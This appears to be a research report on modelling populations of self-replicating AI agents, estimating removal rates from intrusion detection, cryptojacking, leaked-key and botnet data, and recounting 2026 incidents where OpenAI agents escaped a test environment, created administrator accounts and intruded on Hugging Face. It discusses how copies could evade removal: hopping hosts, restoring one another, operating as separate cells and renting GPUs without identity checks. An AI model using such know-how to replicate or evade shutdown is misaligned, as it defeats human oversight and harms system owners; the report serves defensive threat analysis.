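Crawley and Tanaka derive p(N) by treating an attempt as a search through a tree of possible actions. Each further step multiplies the number of paths to explore, and they assume that it also resolves a constant fraction of the cases that had failed so far. If units divide the search without duplicating work, the chance of failure falls as a power of N:

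p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−g)

p₀ is the success rate at a size N₀ that somebody has tested. The exponent g, the collaboration gain, measures how much extra units help. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population size:

N_crit = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/g)

Populations below the threshold shrink and those above it grow, although no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who studied animals that survive better in groups. If μ is at least κ, there is no threshold, because the population would not grow even if every attempt succeeded.

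In their illustration, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%. If g is 0.035 and μ/κ is 0.20, those 16 agents would die out, but a population of more than about 463 would grow. They therefore argue that tests on small groups cannot show that large deployments are safe.

Crawley and Tanaka compare the collaboration gain, g, with data by fitting the formula to results OpenAI published for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a cybersecurity benchmark. The fits give values of g from 0.025 to 0.069. They present this only as a consistency check, because each fit uses three points and the benchmark did not involve adding agents to a population. They offer no comparable check for μ, but they list it among the quantities that laboratories should measure.

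The placeholder for removal matters a great deal, because the threshold is extremely sensitive to it. Keeping the other values in the illustration fixed, the formula gives:

| μ/κ | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16 |
| 0.15 | 82 |
| 0.20 | 463 |
| 0.25 | 2,900 |
| 0.30 | 21,000 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 million |

Doubling the loss fraction from the illustrated value raises the threshold more than 3,000-fold, and halving it means that the 16 agents are no longer too few to grow. Crawley and Tanaka's own variations, which keep μ/κ at 0.20 and change how agents collaborate, have much smaller effects. If extra agents partly duplicate each other's work, the threshold rises to about 1,714 agents. If a communication bottleneck limits useful work, it is about 550. If agents in large groups hinder each other, growth is possible only between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

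The ratio μ/κ may not be enough to locate the threshold either, because the equation averages over successes and failures. Suppose κ is 1, μ is 0.2, and the population makes one joint attempt per interval. A population of 463 then has a one-in-five chance of growing to 833, and otherwise falls to 370. The average outcome is still 463, but one success and four failures leave only about 341, so most populations of this size would shrink while a few grew very large. A typical population would need about 7,800 units to grow over many intervals. If κ were 0.1 and μ 0.02, the ratio would be the same, but each step would be smaller and about 615 units would be enough.

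### Whether the loss fraction stays constant

Crawley and Tanaka assume that each unit's chance of being lost does not depend on how many others there are. This fits losses that affect units separately, such as a computing budget running out or a stolen password expiring, and it fits detection if defenders are equally likely to find any given unit in a small or a large population. For cases where larger populations attract more attention, they suggest replacing the loss rate μ with a function of population size, μ(N).

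Even a weak dependence of μ/κ on population size would change their result. Near the threshold of 463, doubling the population raises the chance of success by only about two percentage points. If μ/κ is 0.20 at that size and rises by more than two percentage points with each doubling, additions exceed losses below 463 and fall short of them above it. The population would then stop growing at 463 instead of taking off from there.

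The loss fraction could also fall as the population grows, for example because defenders have limited staff. Suppose they can shut down at most 50 units per interval, and each unit working alone adds an average of 0.1 units per interval. The population then shrinks if it is below 500 units and grows if it is above 500, even if the agents never collaborate. The growing backlog of unpatched flaws at companies in 2025 suggests that such limits are realistic, though that is evidence about patching rather than about shutting down AI systems.

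The model also assumes that the mix of units stays fixed as the population grows, though units may differ in their AI models, tools and budgets. Removal would tend to change that mix, because the units easiest to find disappear first. Suppose half the units have a μ of 0.35 and half have a μ of 0.05, and every unit adds 0.15 per interval. The average μ is 0.20, so the model predicts decline. But if new units are as hard to find as the ones that created them, the well-hidden half grows by about 10% per interval and soon makes up nearly the whole population. Cadotte makes this point in general terms, comparing it to antibiotics that kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to spread.

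### Unauthorised copies from an authorised source

Cadotte's model has two populations. The authorised one, H, multiplies by a factor a in each generation. Its members occasionally produce unauthorised copies, U, which can produce more of their own:

H(t+1) = aH(t)

U(t+1) = bU(t) + cH(t)

In Cadotte's model, each authorised agent produces an average of c unauthorised copies per generation, and each unauthorised copy leaves an average of b successors. Cadotte assumes b is below 1, for instance because monitoring removes copies quickly enough. Each unauthorised lineage therefore dies out eventually.

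These equations have no separate removal rate. If copies replicate at a constant rate β and disappear at a constant rate γ, b is β/γ, the R0 of the unauthorised population. A b of 0.5 could describe copies that replicate once a week and last three and a half days, or copies that replicate once a day and last twelve hours. Defenders would have to remove copies seven times as fast in the second case.

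The model does show how little removal can achieve when the source keeps growing. If a is above 1, the unauthorised copies eventually grow as fast as the authorised population, at a constant ratio to it of

U/H = c/(a − b)

Suppose the authorised population grows by 5% per generation, one authorised agent in a thousand produces an unauthorised copy each generation (c = 0.001), and each unauthorised copy leaves an average of 0.5 successors (b = 0.5). There are eventually about 1.8 unauthorised copies per thousand authorised agents. Stopping every unauthorised copy from leaving a successor lowers this only to 0.95, and both populations still double about every 14 generations. Halving c halves the ratio. In Griffioen's account of Mirai, operators similarly sustained a botnet that could not sustain itself, but here the supply of new unauthorised copies grows.

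### Recovery of agent sessions

Wu and colleagues, at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, study how an unsafe plan passes between agents that are already running. In one of their examples, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model counts sessions, where a session is one agent working in one conversation. A session becomes infected when its agent adopts the plan, and nothing in the model copies itself onto a new computer.

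An infected session passes its state to others at a rate λ, and a recipient adopts the plan with probability q. The infected session recovers at a rate γ. If all sessions are alike,

R0 = λq/γ

γ covers both self-correction and outside intervention, such as isolating or resetting the session. Recovery gives no lasting immunity, and a reset session becomes susceptible again.

In the test of adoption, agents received an unfinished task whose earlier steps were already leading towards a prohibited action, with an instruction to continue. The agents in the main comparison carried out the prohibited action 40 to 95% of the time after receiving this unsafe history, compared with 0 to 5% of the time on ordinary tasks in the same 20 scenarios.

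Wu and colleagues warn against treating the remaining 5 to 60% of test runs as recoveries. Those runs include refusals, failed attempts, unfinished answers and timeouts, so some of the agents had not corrected themselves. The percentages are also shares of test runs, not hourly rates. Wu and colleagues state that measuring λ, γ and R0 would require experiments on a cluster of interacting agents.

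The results suggest how fast recovery would have to be to keep R0 below 1. If q were between 0.40 and 0.95, R0 would pass 1 once an infected session reached, on average, 1.05 to 2.5 others before recovering. This range is only a rough guide, because the test counted completed harmful actions and used artificial histories.

Resetting sessions may also do less than the formula implies. Wu and colleagues note that shared files and databases can connect sessions that never run at the same time. A plan on a message board can reach new agents after someone has reset the session that posted it, much as USB drives carried PlugX back to cleaned computers. The effective infectious time is then longer than 1/γ, unless somebody deletes the message.

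*AgentWorm* (2026), a study of prompts that copy themselves between AI agents, assumes that 5% of infections end each cycle, or 50% in an alternative scenario, and measures neither figure.

*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) estimates a recovery rate from data, but the data come from simulated people, controlled by language models, who become alarmed during an evacuation. An SIS model reproduced the combined results fairly well. Fits to individual runs determined the spread rate β and the recovery rate γ poorly, though their ratio was more stable. This is expected when alarm levels off, because the steady level in an SIS model depends only on the ratio. The estimated recovery rate does not measure how fast anyone could remove a replicator.

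### Misbehaviour that developers can see

EleutherAI models the AI systems that help build the next generation of AI. It divides their work into cooperative and uncooperative parts and examines whether the uncooperative part grows as AI takes over more of the development. To suppress uncooperative work, developers must first observe a kind of misbehaviour and then fix it. EleutherAI's shorter account, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, describes documented misbehaviour as the subset that people can work on fixing.

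Let b be the stock of problems that developers have observed but not fixed, and s the stock they have fixed, both relative to the total amount of AI work. The fixed stock changes according to

s′ = ρb − s

The last term accounts for existing fixes covering a shrinking share of AI work as the total grows. When s is steady, s equals ρb, so developers fix a share ρ/(1 + ρ) of the problems they observe, or 56% when ρ is 1.27. EleutherAI's central assumption is that developers observe half of all uncooperative behaviour, so they would suppress about 28% of it.

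Raising ρ can at most bring the suppressed share up to the observed share. In EleutherAI's central projection, the uncooperative share of AI work settles at about 25%. Fixing problems six times as fast brings that share below 10%, but even extremely fast fixing leaves it at about 8%. Roughly tripling the monitoring effort also brings it below 10%, because developers then see more problems.

This is the only one of the four models in the first table whose removal parameter comes from measurements. Anthropic runs the same behavioural audit on successive models and publishes the results in reports. Across five of these reports, after EleutherAI subtracted the lowest possible score, misbehaviour scores fell with a half-life of about four months, or a rate of 0.17 per month. The model's unit of time is based on the growth of AI work, which EleutherAI assumes doubles every five months. In those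 units the rate is about 1.27, with values from individual reports between 1.1 and 2.0.

Falling audit scores can mislead in the same ways as a falling count of infected machines. New misbehaviour that the audit covers offsets some of the fixes, so the true rate of fixing may be higher, as EleutherAI acknowledges. The scores fall without any fix if newer models are better at hiding misbehaviour from the audit. The scores are also points on a scale rather than frequencies.

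More importantly, the four months describe how quickly a developer improves its own line of models. A replicator running on somebody else's computer would not receive the next version, just as computers with Windows Update switched off never ran Microsoft's removal tool. Using 0.17 per month as γ for replicators would therefore be a mistake. The structure of the model is more useful than the number. If defenders can remove only the replicators they can see, the model needs a separate removal rate for hidden ones, and that rate may be close to zero.

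### How long one copy takes

Several of these models count time in attempts, cycles or generations, so their removal terms can't be converted to hours or days without measuring how long replication takes. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports the first such measurements. In these experiments at Palisade Research, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. In one test without human intervention, a model copied itself and each new copy made the next, producing three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes per copy.

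The researchers gave the model the addresses of target machines they had prepared with suitable hardware, one deliberate weakness each and no defences. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step at scale. The times also cover only copies that worked, and in separate tests the same model failed in two thirds of the attempts it agreed to make. The average time per new copy in the real world could therefore be much longer than an hour. The experiment cannot be used to estimate γ, because nobody tried to find the copies and the researchers ended the chain themselves.

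The replication time indicates how quickly defenders would have to remove units in Crawley and Tanaka's illustration. If κ is 1, their ratio of 0.20 means that defenders and other causes together remove units at a rate of 0.20 per attempt.

| Length of an attempt, τ | Removal rate γ | Half-life of a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 54 minutes | 0.22 per hour | 3.1 hours |
| 1 day | 0.20 per day | 3.5 days |
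| 1 week | 0.029 per day | 24 days |

The critical population size is 463 in every row. But if units have a half-life of 3.5 days and an attempt takes 54 minutes instead of a day, μ is only 0.0075. The 16 agents in the illustration, whose attempts succeed 10% of the time, would then grow in number instead of dying out.

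## Setting the removal term for AI replicators from measured rates

Nobody has measured how long AI replicators last before someone shuts them down, so a modeller has to borrow a removal rate from something similar. This takes four steps:

1. Name what the copy runs on, for example a hijacked server, a rented cloud account, a stolen key to an AI company's service or a home computer.
2. Find the measured process that most resembles removal from that host.
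3. Convert the measured time into the model's own time step.
4. Vary the inputs and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Converting a lifetime into a loss fraction

In Crawley and Tanaka's model, μ is the share of running AI systems that the population loses during one attempt to add more. If an attempt takes a time τ, and copies last for a time L on average with a constant removal rate, then

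μ = 1 − e^(−τ/L)

| Mean time to removal, L | μ with 1-hour attempts | μ with 10-day attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4% | Nearly 100% |
| 10 days | 0.4% | 63% |
| 111 weeks (Conficker's median decline) | 0.005% | 1.3% |

Each copy took about an hour in Palisade Research's experiments, where the researchers supplied the target machine. The ten-day figure illustrates how long an attempt might take if the AI first had to find a suitable machine. Air and colleagues note that a target needs enough GPU memory to run the model and enough disk space to store it (about 119 gigabytes for the larger model they tested). Only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs.

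μ depends only on the ratio τ/L, so a search ten times as long has the same effect on μ as removal ten times as fast. Nobody has measured the search time either.

Long attempts also expose a weakness in the model. It credits every unit with a full attempt in each interval, including units that defenders remove partway through. Suppose instead that a copy removed before it finishes achieves nothing. A share 1 − μ of the copies then finish, and each adds κq others on average, where q is the chance of success and κ the number of units a success adds. The population is multiplied by

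(1 − μ)(1 + κq)

in each interval, so it grows only if κq is above e^(τ/L) − 1. When μ is small this is almost the same as the original condition, κq > μ. But if attempts and copies both last ten days, each finished attempt has to add more than 1.72 units, compared with 0.63 in the original model.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

The detection of human intruders is the closest measured process to the removal of an AI copy from a hijacked company server. Air and colleagues compared their copying time with a median detection time of 10 days, from a 2024 report by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and cases involving North Korean IT workers. Intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on network appliances stayed for nearly 400 days.

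Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the overall median to a group of intruders who stay hidden for longer, often on devices at the edge of a network that lack the usual monitoring. The 14-day figure may therefore not suit every server, since whether anyone monitors a machine seems to matter more than who owns it.

If the rate is constant, a median of 14 days corresponds to a mean of 20 days, and a median of 122 days to a mean of 176. Both means are probably too short, because the data mix quick and slow cases and cover only intrusions that somebody found and Mandiant investigated.

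Mandiant also times the whole intrusion into an organisation rather than the removal of each copy. One intrusion can involve many servers, and the responders may clear them all in the same week, so the removals of twenty copies inside one company would not be independent.

Most importantly, these times end when someone notices the intruder, who may keep access for longer. If detection takes a mean time D and removal takes a further mean time C, then

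L = D + C

A modeller who uses a detection time as L is assuming that removal is immediate.

### Detection and removal in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The dates show how much time can pass between detection and removal.

According to OpenAI, agents took over an internal server for software packages on 26 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The server failed late on 4 July. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

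OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July, while the timeline in Fortune (2026) says the attack started on 9 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week. By the time of publication, the company had rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the affected credentials.

OpenAI's monitoring raised a further alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents gained full control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models. They then found one more version, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

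| Episode | Start to detection | Detection to removal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server, from 26 June | 1 day | 8 days |
| Hugging Face, from 9 or 11 July | 2 to 7 days | At most 3 days |
| OpenAI's systems, from 8 July | 11 days | 5.6 hours until responders began stopping runs, 10 days until the last model version was off |

In the June episode, a modeller who counted only detection would set L to one day instead of nine. If each attempt takes one day, μ would then be 63% instead of 11%.

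OpenAI owned the machines and the models in these cases, so it could stop the runs as soon as it decided to. Defenders removing replicators from other people's computers would rarely have that much control. In June, the slow step was deciding to stop the runs. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, which should shorten response times but won't help with intrusions that trigger no alert.

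### How long mining infections last

Crawley and Tanaka name cryptojacking, the secret use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, as a precedent for AI systems that take over computing power. The best data on how long such infections last come from Bijmans's 2019 thesis, *Inadvertently Making Cybercriminals Rich*, which followed an attack on MikroTik routers for ten months. Attackers controlled up to 1.4 million routers in total, and more than 440,000 at the peak. Half of the infections ended within 18 days, and 30% lasted longer than 50 days. If infections had ended at a constant rate with the same median, only 15% would have lasted that long.

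The thesis's summary gives no mean infection time, but the other figures put it between 19 and 95 days within the study period. The lower limit follows from 30% of infections lasting at least 50 days and another 20% lasting at least 18. The upper limit assumes that about 440,000 routers were infected for the whole ten months, which would average 95 days for each of the 1.4 million.

Bijmans describes routers whose infections ended as patched, but a router could also leave an attacker's pool because a rival took it over. Over the year, 55% of the routers carried more than one miner's key, and 15% carried five or more. In some cases attackers were switching their own keys, and in others a rival had probably taken over the router. Some routers kept contacting the first attacker's server after another attacker had taken over, so the end of one infection did not always mean the router was clean.

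The routers inserted a mining script into the web pages that people visited, and the visitors' browsers did the mining, so a router's owner had little reason to notice. An AI model running on a hijacked GPU would use computing power that the owner is paying for, so these lifetimes are probably too long for AI replicators.

### How long leaked keys keep working

An AI system can also run more agents through a stolen key to a cloud or AI service, and these agents stop when someone revokes the key. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) has the most useful data on revocation. The company, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, retested keys and passwords that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% in January 2026. The drop between those dates implies a removal rate of about 0.09 per year, or a mean remaining life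 of 11 years for those that still worked.

Owners revoke newly leaked keys faster. GitGuardian found that 23% of keys leaked in 2025 no longer worked. If the leaks were spread evenly over the year and the test took place in January 2026, the keys were about six months old on average, which gives a removal rate of around 0.5 per year. GitGuardian says the rest still work because teams fear that replacing a key will break a system that depends on it.

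Eleven years is best treated as an upper limit for L. Many leaked keys sit unused in public code, where nothing draws the owner's attention to them. A key that paid for hundreds of AI agents would run up a bill, which the owner would be more likely to notice. Within days of the intrusion, Hugging Face revoked the credentials that OpenAI's agents had used. GitGuardian's sample also leaves out the fastest revocations, because it contains only keys that still worked when the company first checked them.

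### Matching each host to a measured rate

The table gives the closest measured rate for each kind of host. The rates for phishing pages, command servers and Conficker come from studies of those threats. Where the source measures only detection, the true μ is lower than the table shows.

| Where the copy runs | Closest measured process | Mean time, L | μ, 1-hour attempts | μ, 10-day attempts | Confidence |
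|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored company server | Detection of intruders (Kutscher) | 20 days | 0.2% | 39% | Moderate: similar machines, but detection only |
| Unmonitored server | Detection of spies (Kutscher) | 176 days | 0.02% | 5.5% | Low: these intruders were skilled at hiding |
| Unmonitored server | Mining attack on routers (Bijmans) | 19 to 95 days | 0.04 to 0.2% | 10 to 41% | Low: the routers did not do the mining |
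| Rented cloud account | Takedown of phishing pages | 54 hours | 1.8% | 99% | Low: strangers see and report phishing pages |
| Rented cloud account | Shutdown of criminal apps' command servers | 164 days | 0.03% | 5.9% | Low: start and end dates are uncertain |
| Stolen key | Revocation of leaked keys (GitGuardian) | Up to 11 years | 0.001% | 0.2% | Very low: many of the keys were probably unused |
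| Home computer | Decline of Conficker | 111 weeks | 0.005% | 1.3% | Low: new infections hid some of the cleanup |
| AI developer's own servers | OpenAI's responses in July | About 10 days | 0.4% | 63% | Low: one incident |

For home computers, 111 weeks is probably much too long. Conficker ran quietly in the background, but an AI model that filled the memory of a gaming PC's graphics card would slow down the owner's games. Owners could then remove it as quickly as they removed the file viruses that stopped Windows from starting.

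The two matches for a rented account, phishing pages and command servers, have removal rates that differ by a factor of more than 70, and there is no good reason to pick a value between them. The better match depends on whether the copy does anything that outsiders can see and complain about. A copy that sends spam or attacks other networks resembles a phishing page, while one that quietly does paid work resembles a command server or an ordinary customer.

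A rented copy can also run out of money. Air and colleagues give a price of $5 to $8 an hour for the two H100 GPUs that their larger model needs, and $1 to $2 an hour for the single A100 that the smaller ones need. A copy with $1,000 and no income would last five to eight days on the larger setup and three to six weeks on the smaller one, even if no provider looked for it.

### Testing whether the match changes the answer

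The condition for growth can be rearranged to give the shortest mean lifetime at which a population grows:

L = τ/ln(1 + κq)

The Palisade experiments provide success rates for q, at least against easy targets. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, produced a working copy of itself in 33% of the attempts it agreed to make. A larger model had a success rate of only 6% at the third link of a chain. If each success adds one unit, copies have to last 3.5 attempts on average in the first case and 17 in the second.

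| Length of an attempt | Lifetime needed at 33% success | Lifetime needed at 6% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.5 hours | 17 hours |
| 1 day | 3.5 days | 17 days |
| 10 days | 35 days | 172 days |

If each attempt takes one hour, the population grows whichever measured removal rate the modeller chooses, because even phishing pages last 54 hours. If each attempt takes ten days, the result depends on that choice. At 33% success, the population shrinks on monitored company servers, where copies last about 20 days plus cleanup time, unless cleanup takes more than two weeks. It grows on unmonitored servers at the removal rate for spies, and on home computers at the removal rate for Conficker.

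The success rates are uncertain in both directions. They are too high for real servers because the targets were deliberately easy, but AI models are improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, installed a working copy of another model in 81% of its attempts. At that rate, copies would need to last for only 1.7 attempts.

Crawley and Tanaka's threshold for collaborating agents is even more sensitive to how long an attempt takes. With one-hour attempts and a κ of 1, every μ in the matching table is low enough for the 16 agents in their illustration to grow in number. With ten-day attempts and a ten-day lifetime, their formula gives a threshold of about two trillion agents. The model is therefore of little use for studying real populations until someone measures the length of an attempt.

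### Why AI replicators might be removed faster

GPU servers are scarcer and more expensive than PCs, so their owners have more reason to watch them. An AI copy could also leave far more signs than Conficker left on PCs. Air and colleagues list several, including a very large file transfer, unusual GPU activity, a new program serving an AI model, and network scanning.

These signs are less distinctive than they sound, because companies that use AI routinely move large models between servers. The copies in the Palisade experiments also transferred the files by four different methods and set themselves up in different ways, so a defender could not look for a single pattern.

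Defenders can use AI too. At Hugging Face, an AI system that sorts security alerts first flagged the intrusion, and AI agents then went through a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. The malware rates mostly come from years when people did this work by hand, so removal could now be faster wherever defenders have such tools. But the commercial AI models that Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attack data, because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines.

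A provider or developer can also act on many copies at once. If all the copies run through one company's service, that company can cut them off without finding the people whose keys the copies stole. Nobody could cut off all the PCs infected with Conficker this way.

### Why they might be removed more slowly

A copy that carries its own model does not depend on a central service. Botnets often lose much of their usefulness when defenders take over their command servers, but each Palisade copy had the whole model and could choose its own next steps. Air and colleagues conclude that once such copies spread there is "no single off switch", because defenders have to disable every copy.

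Patching a server does not remove a model file that is already on it. Microsoft's removal tool deletes PC malware automatically, but doing the same with model files would be difficult, because an open-weight model on a hijacked server may be identical to the copies that thousands of legitimate users have downloaded. A removal tool would have to tell them apart by what the model was doing.

Copies could also move before defenders reach them. The attack on Hugging Face used many short-lived environments, and its control servers moved themselves between public services. The short life of each environment is therefore a poor guide to how long the operation lasts. Phishing campaigns similarly outlive their individual pages.

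Copies might also restore each other. Suppose defenders clear each server after ten days on average, but in four cases out of five a neighbouring copy reinstalls the model almost at once. The effective lifetime is then 50 days, and μ for ten-day attempts falls from 63% to 18%. No one has measured how often this would happen. OpenAI's agents returned three days after the company took their server offline, but through a new flaw rather than from a surviving copy.

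Intruders are more likely to return when the investigation is incomplete. Kutscher notes that many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. If an intruder has been present for 400 days, those organisations no longer have logs from the break-in, so responders may not learn how the intruder got in or which other machines are affected. Unlike Mirai, BRICKSTORM also routinely survives reboots and standard cleanup.

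Fast removal is most plausible in large data centres, where somebody pays for every GPU-hour and one operator can shut everything down, and least plausible for small models on machines that nobody monitors. The two cases therefore need separate values of μ.

### Whether access to paid computing power is easy to cut off

In an online forum debate about AI agents that pay for their own computing power, one participant argued that it would be hard to stop such agents from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computers. They also thought that more agents doing more work would be easier to detect and shut down.

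Others replied that huge numbers of GPUs are already in private hands around the world and that many companies rent them out with minimal identity checks. One participant had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before without any identity check. Agents could also recruit people to buy hardware in shops, or set up fake start-ups to order it. If they worked as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, finding one would not expose the others. However, the main defender of this view conceded that the world could probably shut rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply, and claimed only that eliminating them completely would be difficult.

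The two sides were partly answering different questions. Identity checks on new customers reduce the number of copies that start, which lowers κ or q. Stricter registration seems to reduce new phishing domains in the same way. Identity checks raise μ only if providers also apply them to existing customers. Blocking rent payments ends existing copies as well as preventing new ones, because rent is due every hour or month. Rented computers are therefore easier to clear than hijacked ones, if defenders can tell which payments to block.

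The removal rate also depends on the size of the model. Participants estimated that the largest models would not fit on one eight-GPU server, and one participant worked through a case with 20 servers. If losing any one server stops the copy, its removal rate is 20 times that of a single server. If each server lasts 20 days on average, the whole copy lasts one day on average, unless it can replace lost servers quickly. Models that run on one GPU do not have this weakness.

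In a discussion after the OpenAI incident, a sceptic asked how copies could go unnoticed on such scarce and expensive hardware. Others replied that an agent with money can still pay for scarce hardware, and that security is poor even at AI companies. The incident gives the second reply some support, since OpenAI took 11 days to respond to activity on its own systems. But the incident involved tests that OpenAI was running deliberately, so there was no unexplained bill to attract attention.

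### Shutdowns that hit many copies at once

Using a constant μ means assuming that copies disappear independently and that roughly the same share is lost in every interval. If one company can close most of the accounts, the copies instead survive for a long time and then nearly all disappear at once.

Browser-based cryptocurrency mining had such a shutdown in March 2019, when the company Coinhive closed. According to *The Dangerous Combo* (2022), 81% of the websites that mined in their visitors' browsers between 2017 and 2019 used Coinhive's scripts. *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?* (2020) checked 2,770 websites that had been mining before the closure and found that 99% had stopped. Some had probably stopped for other reasons, since not all of them depended on Coinhive and Bijmans attributes the closure itself to a fall in the price of the cryptocurrency Monero.

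For example, suppose a population of AI systems grows by 15% per interval and has a 10% chance in each interval of a shutdown that removes 99% of it. The average loss is 9.9% per interval, and a model with a constant μ of 9.9% predicts growth of about 3.6% per interval. However, a typical population dies out, because it needs 33 intervals to recover from each shutdown and shutdowns come every ten intervals on average. The average size across many such populations still grows by 3.6% per interval, but only because a few escape a shutdown for a long time and become very large.

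If shutdowns came once every hundred intervals instead, the population would usually recover in between. With one-hour intervals, 33 intervals is less than a day and a half, so weekly shutdowns would not contain the population. With ten-day intervals, 33 intervals is 11 months, so one shutdown every six months would be enough to contain it.

A second shutdown may not work as well as the first, though. Coinhive was already closed, and the 1% of mining sites that survived its closure were running eight other scripts. By tracking those scripts, the researchers found 632 mining sites. Symantec later reported a 163% increase in browser mining after the second quarter of 2020. If activity had fallen to 1% of its earlier level, that increase would bring it only to 2.6%, so most of the reduction from the shutdown would have lasted.

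The model therefore works better with two kinds of loss, a small constant μ for copies that defenders find one at a time and occasional shutdowns at each provider. The effect of the shutdowns depends on how the copies are distributed. If the population in the example were always spread evenly over ten providers, each with an independent 10% chance of a shutdown, it would typically grow by about 3% per interval, close to the constant-μ prediction. If the ten providers shared information and acted on the same day, the population would die out as before.
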